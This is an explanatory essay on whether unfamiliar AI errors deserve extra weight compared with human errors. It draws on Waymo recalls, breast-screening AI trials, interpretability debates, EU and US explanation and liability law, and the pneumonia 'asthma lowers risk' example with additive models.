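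The failures of November 2026 are harder to match with human habits. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo cars drove into closed freeway lanes eight times between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo updated the software on 6 November, but *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) describes three more cars entering lanes marked as closed by cones days later. California barred Waymo from the state's freeways, and the company stopped using freeways nationwide. Nobody was hurt. People sometimes drive into roadworks too, but Waymo's crash comparison covers only surface streets, so its good record there is little evidence of how safe the cars are on freeways.

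The other November recall followed a collision at an intersection where an officer was directing traffic. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), the car had followed the officer's directions before something temporarily hid the officer from view. Rivers describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals. If the car moved because it could no longer detect the officer, as these accounts suggest, this is the clearest of the three examples of an AI-specific error, because a competent driver knows that an instruction to stop still applies when the officer is hidden.

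### Cancers that only one side misses

Breast-cancer screening raises the same issue. In MASAI, a Swedish trial, Kristina Lång and colleagues randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI. The AI scored each mammogram for risk and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist then read each low-risk mammogram, and two read each high-risk one. Screening with AI found 338 cancers, compared with 262 in the standard group, with hardly any more false alarms and 44% fewer readings.

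The final results, published in *The Lancet* in 2026, also covered cancers diagnosed between screening rounds. There were 1.55 such cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it. Screening had missed some of these cancers, while others may not have been visible at the time. The results showed that screening with AI was no worse, but the difference was too small to show that it was better. A radiologist looked at every mammogram, so the trial doesn't show which cancers the AI would have missed on its own.

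*International evaluation of an AI system for breast cancer screening* (McKinney et al., 2020) compared an AI system with six US radiologists on the same 500 cases. The AI was more accurate overall. It caught one cancer that all six radiologists missed, but it also missed one that all six caught. The researchers found no clear pattern in such cases, and six readers are too few to show that only an AI would make that kind of error. Still, the patient whose cancer the AI missed would have been better off with any of the six radiologists, even though the AI finds more cancers.

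### The case for counting harm alone

An injury is just as bad for the person who suffers it whether its cause is familiar or strange. If the goal is to reduce injuries, the system that causes fewer is better. In *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, Jonathan Adkins, head of the Governors Highway Safety Association, complains that people have expected automated vehicles to be flawless while quietly accepting the human driving record. Waymo cites a RAND Corporation study that modelled when to introduce driverless cars. In the model, introducing cars only slightly safer than human drivers prevented more harm than waiting years for much safer ones.

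Someone who disagrees can say how much more an unfamiliar error should count. Let an ordinary error cost 1 and an AI-specific error cost c, and suppose for now that all 25 of the AI's new errors are unfamiliar in kind. The person's errors then cost 100, and the AI's cost 35 + 25c. The AI is better only if

35 + 25c < 100, or c < 2.6.

The limit of 2.6 is the number of errors the AI removes divided by the number it adds (65 / 25). At c = 3 the AI's errors would have a weighted total of 110, compared with 100 for the person, so one would keep the person and accept 40 more errors to avoid the 25 new ones. The limit also depends on how many of the new errors are unfamiliar. If a careful colleague might have made 20 of the 25, only five get the extra weight, and the AI is better for any c below 9.

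The same calculation works for Waymo, even on the very harsh assumption that no human driver would have caused any of its 183 injury crashes. Human drivers would have had 1,024 injury crashes, so Waymo's cars are still better unless each of their crashes is judged more than 5.6 times as bad as an ordinary one. For crashes with serious injuries the limit is about 19 times, based on only three crashes. Teoh and colleagues found that driverless cars were seldom the main contributor to the crashes they were in, so the true limits are higher.

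A critic who rejects a system with such a large advantage has to explain why an unfamiliar kind of injury should count several times as much as a familiar one, or identify harm that the totals leave out.

### Reasons to weigh unfamiliar errors more

One reason to give new kinds of error extra weight is that existing safeguards assume human drivers. Cones and hand signals work because people understand their purpose, and fines work because most people who pay one drive more carefully afterwards. A fine doesn't affect how a Waymo car drives until an engineer changes the software. Courts have a similar difficulty with liability. But if the safeguards fail and more people get hurt, the crash totals already include those injuries, so the extra weight would count the same harm twice.

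This argument is stronger for harm that is too rare to have appeared in the totals so far. The 12 school-bus citations involved no collision, but by the usual statistical standard, so few cases are compatible with a collision risk as high as 22% per pass. Waymo points out that the car's sensors kept monitoring for people as it passed the bus, so the real risk is probably far lower, but the record of violations isn't enough to establish that.

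A more serious concern is that many copies of a system can make the same mistake at once. Suppose each of 3,000 cars has a 1-in-1,000 chance of making a certain mistake on a given day. If they err independently, about three will make it each day. If they run the same software and the mistake depends on something they all encounter at once, there may be none for two or three years and then 3,000 in a day. The long-run average is the same, but the second pattern is worse if harm grows faster than the number of errors, for example if crashes overwhelm the emergency services. A good record may also mean only that the cars have not yet encountered the conditions that cause the mistake.

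Shared software can also make errors easier to fix. Waymo changed the behaviour of its whole fleet within two weeks, which nobody could do with 3,000 human drivers. But this helps only if the fix works, and both the school-bus and the closed-lane failures continued after an update. Repetition is a reason to worry about any error that a whole fleet shares, including the ordinary kind that humans make. It supports testing for failures that could happen everywhere at once, but it doesn't require giving each strange error more weight.

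Unfamiliar errors may also be harder for other people to avoid. Pedestrians often take a stopped car as a sign that it is safe to cross, so a Waymo that stops for a school bus and then sets off may surprise a child more than a driver who never slows down. If such surprises were common enough to outweigh the cars' advantages, they should show up in injuries to people outside the car. But Waymo had 93% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians than the human benchmark and 86% fewer with cyclists. Teoh and colleagues also found that other vehicles ran into the back of Waymo's cars 40% less often than into the back of human-driven cars, although Waymo's smaller improvement in front-to-rear crashes might suggest that its braking surprises the drivers behind. Human drivers can be hard to anticipate too, for example when they are drunk. Surprise may make particular errors more dangerous, but so far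 it has not cancelled out the overall gain in safety.

The remaining reason is fairness, because total errors can fall while harm shifts onto new people. Suppose all 25 of the AI's new errors fall on one group that makes up 100 of the 1,000 cases, while the person's errors and the shared ones are spread evenly. Errors in that group would rise from 10 to about 28, while errors among everyone else would fall from 90 to about 32. No single value of c describes this problem well, since the objection would be just as strong if the 25 errors were ordinary ones.

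Whether a system with fewer errors is the better choice depends largely on whether it lowers each person's risk or only the average. If everyone's risk falls and nobody can tell in advance whom the new errors will harm, everyone has a reason to accept the change, including those who are later harmed. If an identifiable group faces a higher risk, its members can reasonably object to being put in more danger for other people's benefit. Waymo's figures show large reductions in injury crashes for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists (82% for motorcyclists), so harm has not moved from one of these groups to another. The figures do not separately cover children getting on and off school buses. Checking whether such groups are worse off requires counting errors for each group, which is possible even when nobody understands why the errors occur.

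### How people judge such errors

People seem to judge a system more harshly when it makes a mistake they would not make. Müller (2025), in *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation*, showed 33 participants 48 sequences of ten pictures, each with people near railway tracks. Red highlights marked the people an AI had supposedly detected, although Müller had placed the highlights by hand. In a third of the sequences, the highlights covered everyone. In another third, they left out someone who was hard to see or recognise (a plausible miss), and in the rest, someone in plain view (an implausible miss).

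Participants rated the AI's performance from 0 to 100. The average was 95.0 for perfect detection, 66.2 for plausible misses and 53.9 for implausible ones. The difference between the two kinds of miss was large by statistical standards. Its partial eta squared was 0.66, which means that it accounted for 66% of the variation left after setting aside other effects and general differences between participants. But participants took off 28.8 points for a plausible miss and 41.1 for an implausible one, about 1.4 times as much, so most of the deduction was for missing someone at all rather than for missing someone obvious. Ratings don't measure how much harm an error does, but if c were 1.4, the AI in the running example would still be the better choice.

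Part of the difference may be due to danger rather than strangeness. The people in the implausible misses tended to be closer to the train, and danger strongly affected the ratings, even though Müller had told participants that the AI could not judge it. For plausible misses, the average rating ranged from 36.3 when the person was on the tracks close to the train to 81.9 when the person was far away and clear of the tracks. For people on the tracks close to the train, implausible misses scored higher than plausible ones (44.9 against 36.3), though Müller did not test that difference, and plausible misses scored higher in most other positions.

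The order of the pictures may also have mattered. In a plausible miss, the AI often took longer to detect someone in the distance, but in an implausible one, it stopped detecting a person it had already detected. Participants often mentioned this in their explanations. The Waymo car that apparently stopped obeying an officer it could no longer see made a similar mistake. Two further experiments, each with 33 new participants, replicated the results for danger but did not include implausible misses. All the participants were laypeople, and safety inspectors might judge differently.

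Research on *algorithm aversion* suggests that people react strongly to machine errors of any sort. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey ran five experiments for *Algorithm Aversion* (2015). Participants could tie their pay to a statistical model's forecasts or to a person's. Those who had watched the model make forecasts, and so had seen it err, were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it outperform the human forecaster.

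Later work narrowed this finding. In *Algorithm appreciation* (2019), Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found that people gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm instead of a person. Their participants usually had not seen the algorithm fail. Benedikt Berger and colleagues partly reconciled the two results in *Watch Me Improve* (2021). Their participants had no general dislike of a computer's advice at first but relied on it less after seeing it err, and evidence that it was learning from its errors reduced this effect. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey reported in 2018 that people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts even slightly.

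These experiments measure how people respond to a machine that errs, and were not designed to compare familiar errors with strange ones. A forecast that is somewhat too high is a mistake anyone might make. Algorithm aversion can therefore lead people to reject a better system even if it makes no AI-specific errors.

It is sometimes reasonable to react more strongly to strange errors, because they can be evidence about future ones. A detector that misses a person in plain view may have a fault that will appear in many other places, whereas missing a distant figure in fog is an ordinary limitation. The weight of such evidence depends on what else is known. Waymo's cars have driven 271 million miles on surface streets, so one more odd failure there should change the estimate of their safety very little. They have driven much less on freeways, so 11 entries into closed lanes there are important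 evidence.

Public reaction can also cause harm. Teoh and colleagues note that two notorious crashes were enough to reduce public confidence and shut down driverless programmes. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, and later a car from Cruise, owned by General Motors, dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. If a strange error leads people to abandon a safer system, the harm from that error includes the injuries the system would have prevented. A regulator or company therefore has good reason to work hard to prevent such errors, even if it believes the injuries they cause are no worse than any others.

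## Why ask a system that performs well to be understandable?

People can count Waymo's crashes without understanding its software, and if a count can show that a system is safer than the people it replaces, it isn't obvious why the system should also have to be understandable. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017) lists postal code sorting and aircraft collision avoidance among the systems that need no explanation. The paper traces the need for explanations to goals that people can't state completely. Uncertainty alone doesn't create that need, because engineers can, for example, calculate how uncertain an estimate of a missile's position is. But a lender that wants a fair loan model can't measure fairness without a formula for it, and any formula may leave out part of what the lender meant by "fair".

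Weld and Bansal list seven reasons for wanting intelligibility. An AI system may have the wrong objective, rely on inadequate features, or face conditions that differ from those it was trained on. Its users may want to control it, learn from it, or have a reason before they accept its decisions. The law may also require an explanation. Accuracy alone isn't enough in any of these cases, but an explanation isn't always the best way to provide what is missing.

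### What an accuracy figure misses

An accuracy figure measures success at the task the designers wrote down, which may not be the task they meant. Weld and Bansal point out that even a perfect score is not enough when the two differ. They cite Lipton's example of a hiring model that should balance productivity, ethics and legality, which is very hard to write as a formula. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* gives the example of a clinical system that aims to control cholesterol without considering whether patients will stick to the treatment. Once designers notice such an omission, testing is usually a better remedy than explanation. A clinic can count the patients who stopped taking their tablets, and an employer can compare error rates for different groups of applicants. An explanation helps most before anyone has noticed the omission, because a reader may see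 that the model rewards something it shouldn't.

A model can also score well for a reason that won't hold elsewhere. Learning algorithms use whatever predicts the outcome in their data, including stand-ins for facts the data leave out. One model rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk because hospitals had treated them more aggressively. Testing on more patients from the same hospitals would only confirm the pattern. Data from places with different treatment could expose it, but someone would have to suspect the problem before collecting the data. A doctor who can read the model may immediately spot a problem that ordinary testing would miss.

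Accuracy figures go out of date, too. Spammers change their messages to get past filters, and Weld and Bansal argue that intelligibility helps users tell when a model no longer suits its conditions. Continued measurement is often an easier way to tell, since people notice spam in their inbox the same day. But a bank that makes five-year loans may not learn for years which borrowers will default. In the meantime, someone who understands its model can check whether it relies on anything that has changed, such as interest rates.

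Accuracy doesn't show whether a user can correct the system either. A news feed may predict well what most people will read and still keep showing football to someone who has lost interest in it. Weld and Bansal expect people to give better instructions if they know why the system did something unwanted. That is plausible when the obvious correction fails, for example because a housemate uses the same account. In simpler cases a "show me less of this" button is enough, and a designer can test whether it works without explaining the system to users.

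User acceptance is a weaker reason. A patient who learns that a kidney has to come out will ask why, and Weld and Bansal cite evidence that people accept an algorithm's decision more readily if it comes with an explanation. But they also cite the psychologist Derek Koehler, who found that merely presenting an explanation for a claim makes people think the claim more likely to be true. *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (Zerilli, Knott and colleagues, 2019) describes a 1978 experiment in which people were more willing to let someone jump the queue for a photocopier if that person gave a reason, even if the reason was "because I have to make copies". If an explanation raises acceptance whether or not the decision is right, a good track record is a better basis for trust.

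For people who use AI to learn about the world, the explanation is the purpose. Scientists train models to find patterns in large datasets, and AlphaGo, a program that defeated leading Go players, changed how people understand the game. Testing a model's performance can't replace an explanation here, though researchers still need experiments to find out whether a pattern in the model is causal.

AI-specific errors make all forms of testing harder because people choose the tests and tend to look for failures they can imagine. An engineer would certainly check that a car stops for a school bus, but might not think to check whether its software then classifies the car as blocking the bus. The people who checked *Humanity's First Exam* likewise saw nothing unusual about a puzzle that most models failed. Someone may find a strange rule in a readable model before the rule causes harm, but only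 by looking at the right part.

### The case for testing instead

Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that medicine already depends on treatments nobody can fully explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century and still aren't certain why it works. Structural engineers can explain why a bridge will stand because they know almost all the relevant causes. Doctors rarely know that much, so they rely on trials that show whether a treatment works even when nobody can say why.

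Plausible explanations have also harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less drastic operations because, in theory, removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return. Trials eventually showed that the theory was wrong. In another trial, researchers gave people at high risk of lung cancer high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A, but stopped early because these people developed more cancer and died more often than the control group. London sees a similar danger in explanations of AI. Suppose a hospital learns that its model treats a negative cocaine test as a sign that a patient will be readmitted. The hospital still doesn't know what causes readmission, and could do harm by acting as if it did.

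London would have regulators treat models much like drugs. They would approve each model only for particular tasks, after trials against standard care. Developers would test it on data from several settings and look for the conditions in which its accuracy breaks down, and audits would continue after approval. London regards a less accurate model as a risk to patients, who may go undiagnosed or have unnecessary tests, and calls a blanket preference for simpler models "simply a lethal prejudice". In the running example of 1,000 cases, choosing a readable model that made 80 errors over an opaque one that made 60 would mean 20 more wrong decisions. (Whether a readable model has to be less accurate is a separate question.)

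The comparison with drugs is weaker for software that keeps changing. An aspirin tablet is the same substance that doctors tested, whereas a single software release changed how Waymo's cars pass school buses. If every release counted as a new drug, each would need a new trial. Trials can also miss rare failures. A model could get through 3,000 cases without a certain kind of error and still make it about 1,000 times in a million decisions. Drug regulators face the same problem with rare side effects, so they monitor patients after approval. An explanation might reveal a rare failure sooner, but there is no guarantee that it will.

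Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) argue in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI* that insisting on the most accurate system could itself be a "lethal prejudice", to use London's phrase. Clinicians may prefer systems they can interpret, and a more accurate system helps nobody if they refuse to use it. The benefits also depend on how doctors and patients interpret the output. This argument is partly a prediction about clinicians, and it doesn't hold everywhere. The radiologists in the MASAI trial found more cancers with AI, although it didn't explain how it worked.

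In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote takes a position between the two, arguing that opacity in medicine is a problem to the extent that it prevents a model from working reliably in new settings or leads clinicians who use it to make worse decisions. Both effects can be measured, so London's trials could settle much of the disagreement, one model at a time.

The philosopher Maya Krishnan questions whether there is a "black box problem". In *Against Interpretability* (2020), Krishnan argues that "interpretable" and similar words have no precise meaning when people apply them to algorithms. Someone who wants to understand a decision may be asking how the model produced it or what justifies it, and an answer to one question may be useless for the other. Pedeferri's summary (2021) quotes Krishnan's comparison with a person who, when asked the reasons for an answer, describes which of their neurons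 were firing.

Krishnan's main objection is that interpretability is usually a means to something else, such as justifying decisions or preventing discrimination. People who define the problem as a lack of interpretability have already chosen one solution and may overlook better ones. If a bank wants to know whether its model discriminates, it can compare the model's decisions and errors across groups of applicants. An explanation of one refusal wouldn't reveal the pattern, and a model that anyone can read may still discriminate. *A Means-End Account of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022) describes a chain in which a technique produces an explanation, which produces understanding, which serves some further goal. Any step can fail. A user may misunderstand an accurate explanation, or understand it but be unable to use it.

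The complaint about vagueness is less damaging to Weld and Bansal's definition, because experiments can test whether a model meets it. Krishnan's argument about means is harder to answer, but it works best when people already know what they are worried about. A bank, for example, can compare only the groups it has thought of. Nobody can run a specific test for a failure that nobody has imagined, so a general ability to inspect the model may be worth having. Krishnan doesn't claim to have made a decisive case for giving up the concept.

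### Do people ask more of machines than of one another?

In 2018 a committee of the UK House of Lords said it was unacceptable to use an AI system that substantially affects someone's life unless the system could fully and satisfactorily explain its decisions. Zerilli and colleagues reply that no human decision-maker meets that standard. Loan officers form an impression of an applicant within seconds. Judges may decide what outcome is fair and then search for a precedent to support it, and research suggests that prejudicial publicity affects them about as much as it affects jurors. People often invent the reasons for their decisions afterwards and sincerely believe them.

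Such reasons are still useful. If Mary stays in on a Saturday night because she is saving for a house, people accept that reason without asking how her brain works. Zerilli and colleagues borrow the philosopher Daniel Dennett's term "intentional stance" for explanations that refer to beliefs and desires and ignore the underlying mechanism. They think an algorithm's explanations should be at a similar level. In one of their examples, a car insurer tells a customer that driving at night for 10% or less of the time would have earned the cheapest rate. This answers a what-if question without describing the model's inner workings, so it would partly meet Weld and Bansal's definition.

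Zerilli and colleagues conclude that the required transparency should depend on what is at stake, not on whether a human or a machine decides. They consider the objection that one algorithm can affect millions of people, and answer that a supreme court's rulings can too. But their principle can lead to stricter rules for machines in practice. If higher stakes call for more transparency, software that controls 3,000 cars should meet a higher standard than the driver of one.

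Defenders of a double standard add that engineers can inspect and redesign software in ways that nobody can with a brain. In 2018 a Boeing 737 Max crashed, killing 189 people, after one faulty sensor caused its flight-control software to push the nose down. The useful explanation for an engineer is that the design relied on a single sensor. Saying that the software "believed" the nose was too high is true in a sense, but it doesn't tell the engineer what to fix. The need for useful explanations is a good reason for investigators to have access to a system's workings, though not for every user to understand them.

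*Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, by Hill, gives the reply that bears most directly on AI-specific errors. Hill accepts that people may be no more transparent than machines, but argues that the processes hidden in each are different. Those behind human decisions evolved slowly and are much the same in everyone, whereas AI systems change quickly and are trained on different data for different goals. Hill says people will go on being racist in predictable ways, but AI may become racist in new ways and conceal it. Plausible reasons from an AI system could make matters worse by disguising a process that would alarm people if they saw it.

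The driving test depends on this shared human background. It takes less than an hour, and no examiner checks whether a learner will stay stopped when a lorry briefly hides the police officer who signalled them to stop. Examiners can assume that anyone able to pass the test already knows to do so. One of Waymo's cars apparently didn't stay stopped in such a situation. A test that is adequate for a person can therefore be inadequate for a machine that does just as well on it.

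However, people may overestimate how well they understand one another. Young (2022) describes research by Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues, who suggest that people worry less about opaque human decisions because they wrongly believe they understand them. This weakens any claim that people can see why a judge or recruiter reached a decision. It matters less for the claim that people can guess where others will go wrong, which requires only that people make similar mistakes. In the experiment by Geirhos and colleagues, a person's own mistakes helped somewhat in predicting other people's mistakes, but hardly at all in predicting those of a widely used network.

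The same experiment also counts against Hill's description of the opacity of AI as diverse, because the errors of two networks overlapped far more than those of two people. Kim and colleagues also found that language models often choose the same wrong answer. AI errors seem less varied than human ones. The difficulty is that people don't know AI errors from their own experience, but they can learn about them from incident reports or by testing other models, as well as from explanations. Hill's argument therefore supports asking for more evidence about a machine than about a person, but that evidence doesn't have to be an explanation.

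### What the law offers someone harmed by such an error

Weld and Bansal also gave legal grounds for intelligibility. They wrote that European law gave citizens a right to an explanation, and that nobody could assess liability for an AI-specific error without understanding the model's decision. A court has since strengthened the right to an explanation, while new liability rules have reduced victims' need to understand the model.

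Two hypothetical cases show how useful these laws are. In the first, a lender rejects a borrower because its model treats many years at the same address as a sign of risk, which no sensible loan officer would do. In the second, a driverless car fails to stop for a pedestrian in plain view and injures them.

#### Data protection

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018. Article 22 restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An organisation may make them only if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A right to "an explanation of the decision" appears only in a non-binding introductory passage, so lawyers disagreed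 for years about whether the right existed. Article 15, which is binding, gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

On 27 February 2025 the EU Court of Justice decided what that phrase requires, in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of the agency's automated credit assessment. The court ruled that the customer had a right to know the procedure and principles the agency actually applied to the customer's data. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would satisfy this right, because neither is concise and intelligible. The court suggested that it might be enough to say how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is close to Weld and Bansal's idea of intelligibility. A company that claims a trade secret must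 show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see.

This could help the borrower a good deal. If the borrower learned that fewer years at the same address would have led to approval, they could point out the absurdity and ask a person to reconsider. A lender can't easily avoid the rule by having an employee approve each score, because the same court held in 2023 that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies on it heavily. But the borrower gains no right to the loan. Compensation under the GDPR requires a breach of the regulation, and a bad prediction isn't necessarily one.

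*The Case Against Explainability* (2023) questions whether explanations given to the people affected can serve their legal purposes. The borrower's explanation, for example, covers only one decision, so the borrower can't see whether the model treats thousands of others the same way. The GDPR probably offers the pedestrian nothing useful, since the harm came from a collision and not from a decision based on personal data.

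#### The AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act contains another right to an explanation. A person can ask an organisation for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part that a high-risk AI system played in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, this right also covers decisions that an employee makes based on a system's output.

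Article 86 applies only to listed uses, including hiring, education, credit scoring, policing and migration. The borrower could use it where the GDPR doesn't already give the same right, but the pedestrian couldn't, because driverless cars aren't on the list. Article 13 requires companies to design high-risk systems so that the organisations using them can interpret the output, and to tell those organisations about the systems' accuracy and known risks. These duties may prevent some errors, but they don't give victims an explanation.

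The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them through the Digital Omnibus on AI. This amending law took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as those for hiring or credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that EU safety law already covers, according to another law firm's summary, Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) considers the original demands on high-risk systems excessive and complains that the amendments are mostly cosmetic and only delay the rules.

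It is less clear when Article 86 takes effect. The article is outside the chapter on high-risk systems, and SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* notes that the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026 hasn't changed, so a lawyer might argue that the right already exists. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for those haven't started, so the borrower can't count on it before December 2027.

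Some transparency duties have begun. Article 50 requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must also mark the output in a form that software can detect. Systems on the market before August had until 2 December 2026 to comply (Lewis Silkin, *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light*, 2026). A mark can show that a machine produced a false statement, but it does not explain why the machine produced it.

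#### Product liability

The EU's new Product Liability Directive offers the pedestrian much more. It counts software, including AI, as a product. The victim has to prove that the product was defective, that harm occurred and that the defect caused it, but not that anyone was careless. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to adopt the directive into national law. It covers products that reach the market after that date, while older rules still apply to earlier products.

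Proving a defect in a large neural network could be impossible for someone outside the company, so the directive makes this easier. If the victim's claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company doesn't comply, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect if the product didn't meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the harm during ordinary use.

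A further presumption applies if, even after disclosure, technical complexity would make it excessively difficult for the victim to prove the defect or the causal link. The victim then has to show only that the missing element is likely, and the company can try to disprove it. The directive's introduction cites having to explain the inner workings of an AI system as an example of such difficulty.

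A court could therefore hold a company liable for an AI-specific error that nobody fully understands, contrary to what Weld and Bansal expected. To defend itself, the company would then be the one needing an explanation. The strangeness of the error might even help the victim. A car that hits someone in plain view looks more like a malfunction than one that hits someone in thick fog, where a careful driver might have done the same.

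The company might respond that its cars injure fewer people than human drivers do. But under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people may expect or that the law requires. Courts will have to decide whether a good average safety record excuses an accident that any competent driver would have avoided. The company may also have a defence if scientific and technical knowledge at the time couldn't have revealed the defect. This defence could matter a great deal for errors that nobody had imagined, although member states can limit it.

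The directive does not help the borrower, because it covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of some personal data, but not a missed loan or discrimination. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability that would have helped with claims for other kinds of harm, but withdrew it in 2025, so such claims depend mainly on national law.

#### Credit denials in the United States

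American borrowers have had a right to reasons for much longer. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 and its Regulation B, a lender that rejects an application must state the specific main reasons or tell the applicant how to ask for them. It can't just say that the applicant's score was too low. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the agency responsible for the regulation, issued guidance that lenders using complex models must still give specific and accurate reasons. The duty to give reasons would remain even if the agency withdrew that guidance, because it is in the regulation itself. If the lender used a credit report, the applicant can also get a free copy and dispute mistakes in it.

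These rules help most when the data are wrong, for example if the report lists a debt the applicant has already paid, and less when the model misuses correct data. According to the official commentary on Regulation B, a lender doesn't have to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It may give the reason as "length of residence" without saying whether the period was too short or too long. The imaginary borrower, turned down for staying at one address for many years, would probably assume that the stay had been too short. The what-if explanation that the EU court described would reveal the mistake.

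## Does an understandable model have to be less accurate?

London's warning about less accurate models matters only if readable models are less accurate, and that depends mostly on the data. For tables of meaningful features, such as age and blood pressure, the best readable models come close to many opaque ones in accuracy, although the newest opaque models have pulled ahead. For images and language, making a model readable still reduces its accuracy considerably.

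### How an additive model makes a prediction

Much of the evidence comes from generalised additive models. The main example that Weld and Bansal use is a version called GA²M, which has terms for pairs of features as well as single ones. For a yes-or-no outcome such as death, it has the form

ln(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

where p is the predicted probability. The left side is the log odds, a scale on which contributions can add up freely while the probability stays between 0 and 1. Each fⱼ is one feature's curve, called a *shape function*. Each fᵢⱼ gives the extra contribution of two features together, which a user can read from a heat map. In a model of pneumonia deaths, for example, cancer raised the risk most for the youngest patients, and separate curves for age and cancer couldn't express that.

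That model comes from Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, who built the curves out of shallow decision trees. A shallow tree asks only a few questions, such as whether the patient is older than 67. The fitting method, called boosting, works roughly as follows:

1. Predict the same baseline risk for everyone.
2. Fit a small tree to the remaining errors, using one feature only, and add a fraction of its output to the prediction.
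3. Do the same for the next feature, and keep cycling through all of them.
4. Add together all the trees for each feature, which gives one step-shaped curve per feature.
5. Rank the possible pairs of features by how much of the remaining error they explain, and add the best few.

Caruana and colleagues repeated this on 100 random resamples of the patients, averaged the results, and used the variation between resamples to set each curve's error bars. They also shifted every curve so that its average contribution was zero, which lets a user delete a term without changing the average prediction.

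Here is a prediction for an 86-year-old with asthma and a very high fever:

| Term | Contribution to log odds |
|---|---|
| **Baseline** | −2.20 |
| **Age 86** | +0.35 |
| **Temperature above 41.5 °C** | +1.00 |
| **Asthma** | −0.30 |
| **Total** | −1.15 |

The baseline corresponds to a 10% risk. The age and fever values are approximately those in the pneumonia model, the asthma value is made up, and all other terms are zero. The predicted risk of death is 1 / (1 + e^1.15), or about 24%. A user can see at once that the fever matters most, and that without its contribution the risk would be about 10%. The user can also see that asthma lowers the predicted risk, which should look wrong to any doctor. Deleting the asthma term raises the prediction to 30%, and redrawing the term so that asthma adds 0.30 raises the prediction to 37%.

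### The asthma rule

Understandable models have sometimes been less accurate. In the mid-1990s, researchers on a large project tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. The most accurate models were neural networks. On one dataset, a network scored 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simple model that gives each feature a single weight. Each score is an AUC, the probability that the model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor.

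The project also tested a less accurate system that learned readable rules, and one of its rules was that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. Pneumonia patients with asthma usually went to intensive care, where aggressive treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have withheld that treatment from patients with asthma.

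The researchers assumed the neural network had learned the same pattern. They knew ways to correct it, such as retraining without the asthma patients, but they couldn't tell what else needed correcting. If pregnant women also received unusually intensive care, for instance, the network might have learned that pregnancy was protective. They therefore chose logistic regression for use on patients. It had learned the asthma pattern too, but they could fix that by changing one weight.

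The asthma rule is an AI-specific error at the kind level, since no competent doctor would treat asthma as protection against pneumonia.

Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets two decades later. It had 46 features for each of 14,199 patients, 10.9% of whom had died. They trained on 9,847 patients and tested on the rest. Their readable model, a GA²M with 46 single-feature terms and 10 pairwise terms, had an AUC of 0.858, compared with 0.849 for boosted trees without the additive restriction and 0.843 for logistic regression. The old neural networks had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on these data, so the GA²M roughly matched them.

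It also learned that asthma lowers risk, and that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain do too, probably for similar reasons. The 1990s team had missed the last two. AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, an abstract of a 2017 talk by Caruana, explains that the old rule-based system had produced no rule about chest pain, although the neural network had probably learned the pattern. Another curve showed that the records contained no heart rates between 40 and 120, because the hospitals had entered normal rates as zero.

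There are several ways to repair the asthma term, each with a drawback. Deleting it makes asthma neutral, which still understates the danger. Redrawing it requires a doctor to estimate the true risk, since the data include few asthma patients who went without intensive care. Weld and Bansal suggest adding the missing information, such as whether the patient had recently seen a lung specialist, and retraining the model, but this works only if that information was recorded. Related terms, such as wheezing, may also reflect part of the same pattern. Any successful repair would probably lower the model's measured accuracy, because patients with asthma in the test data did die less often.

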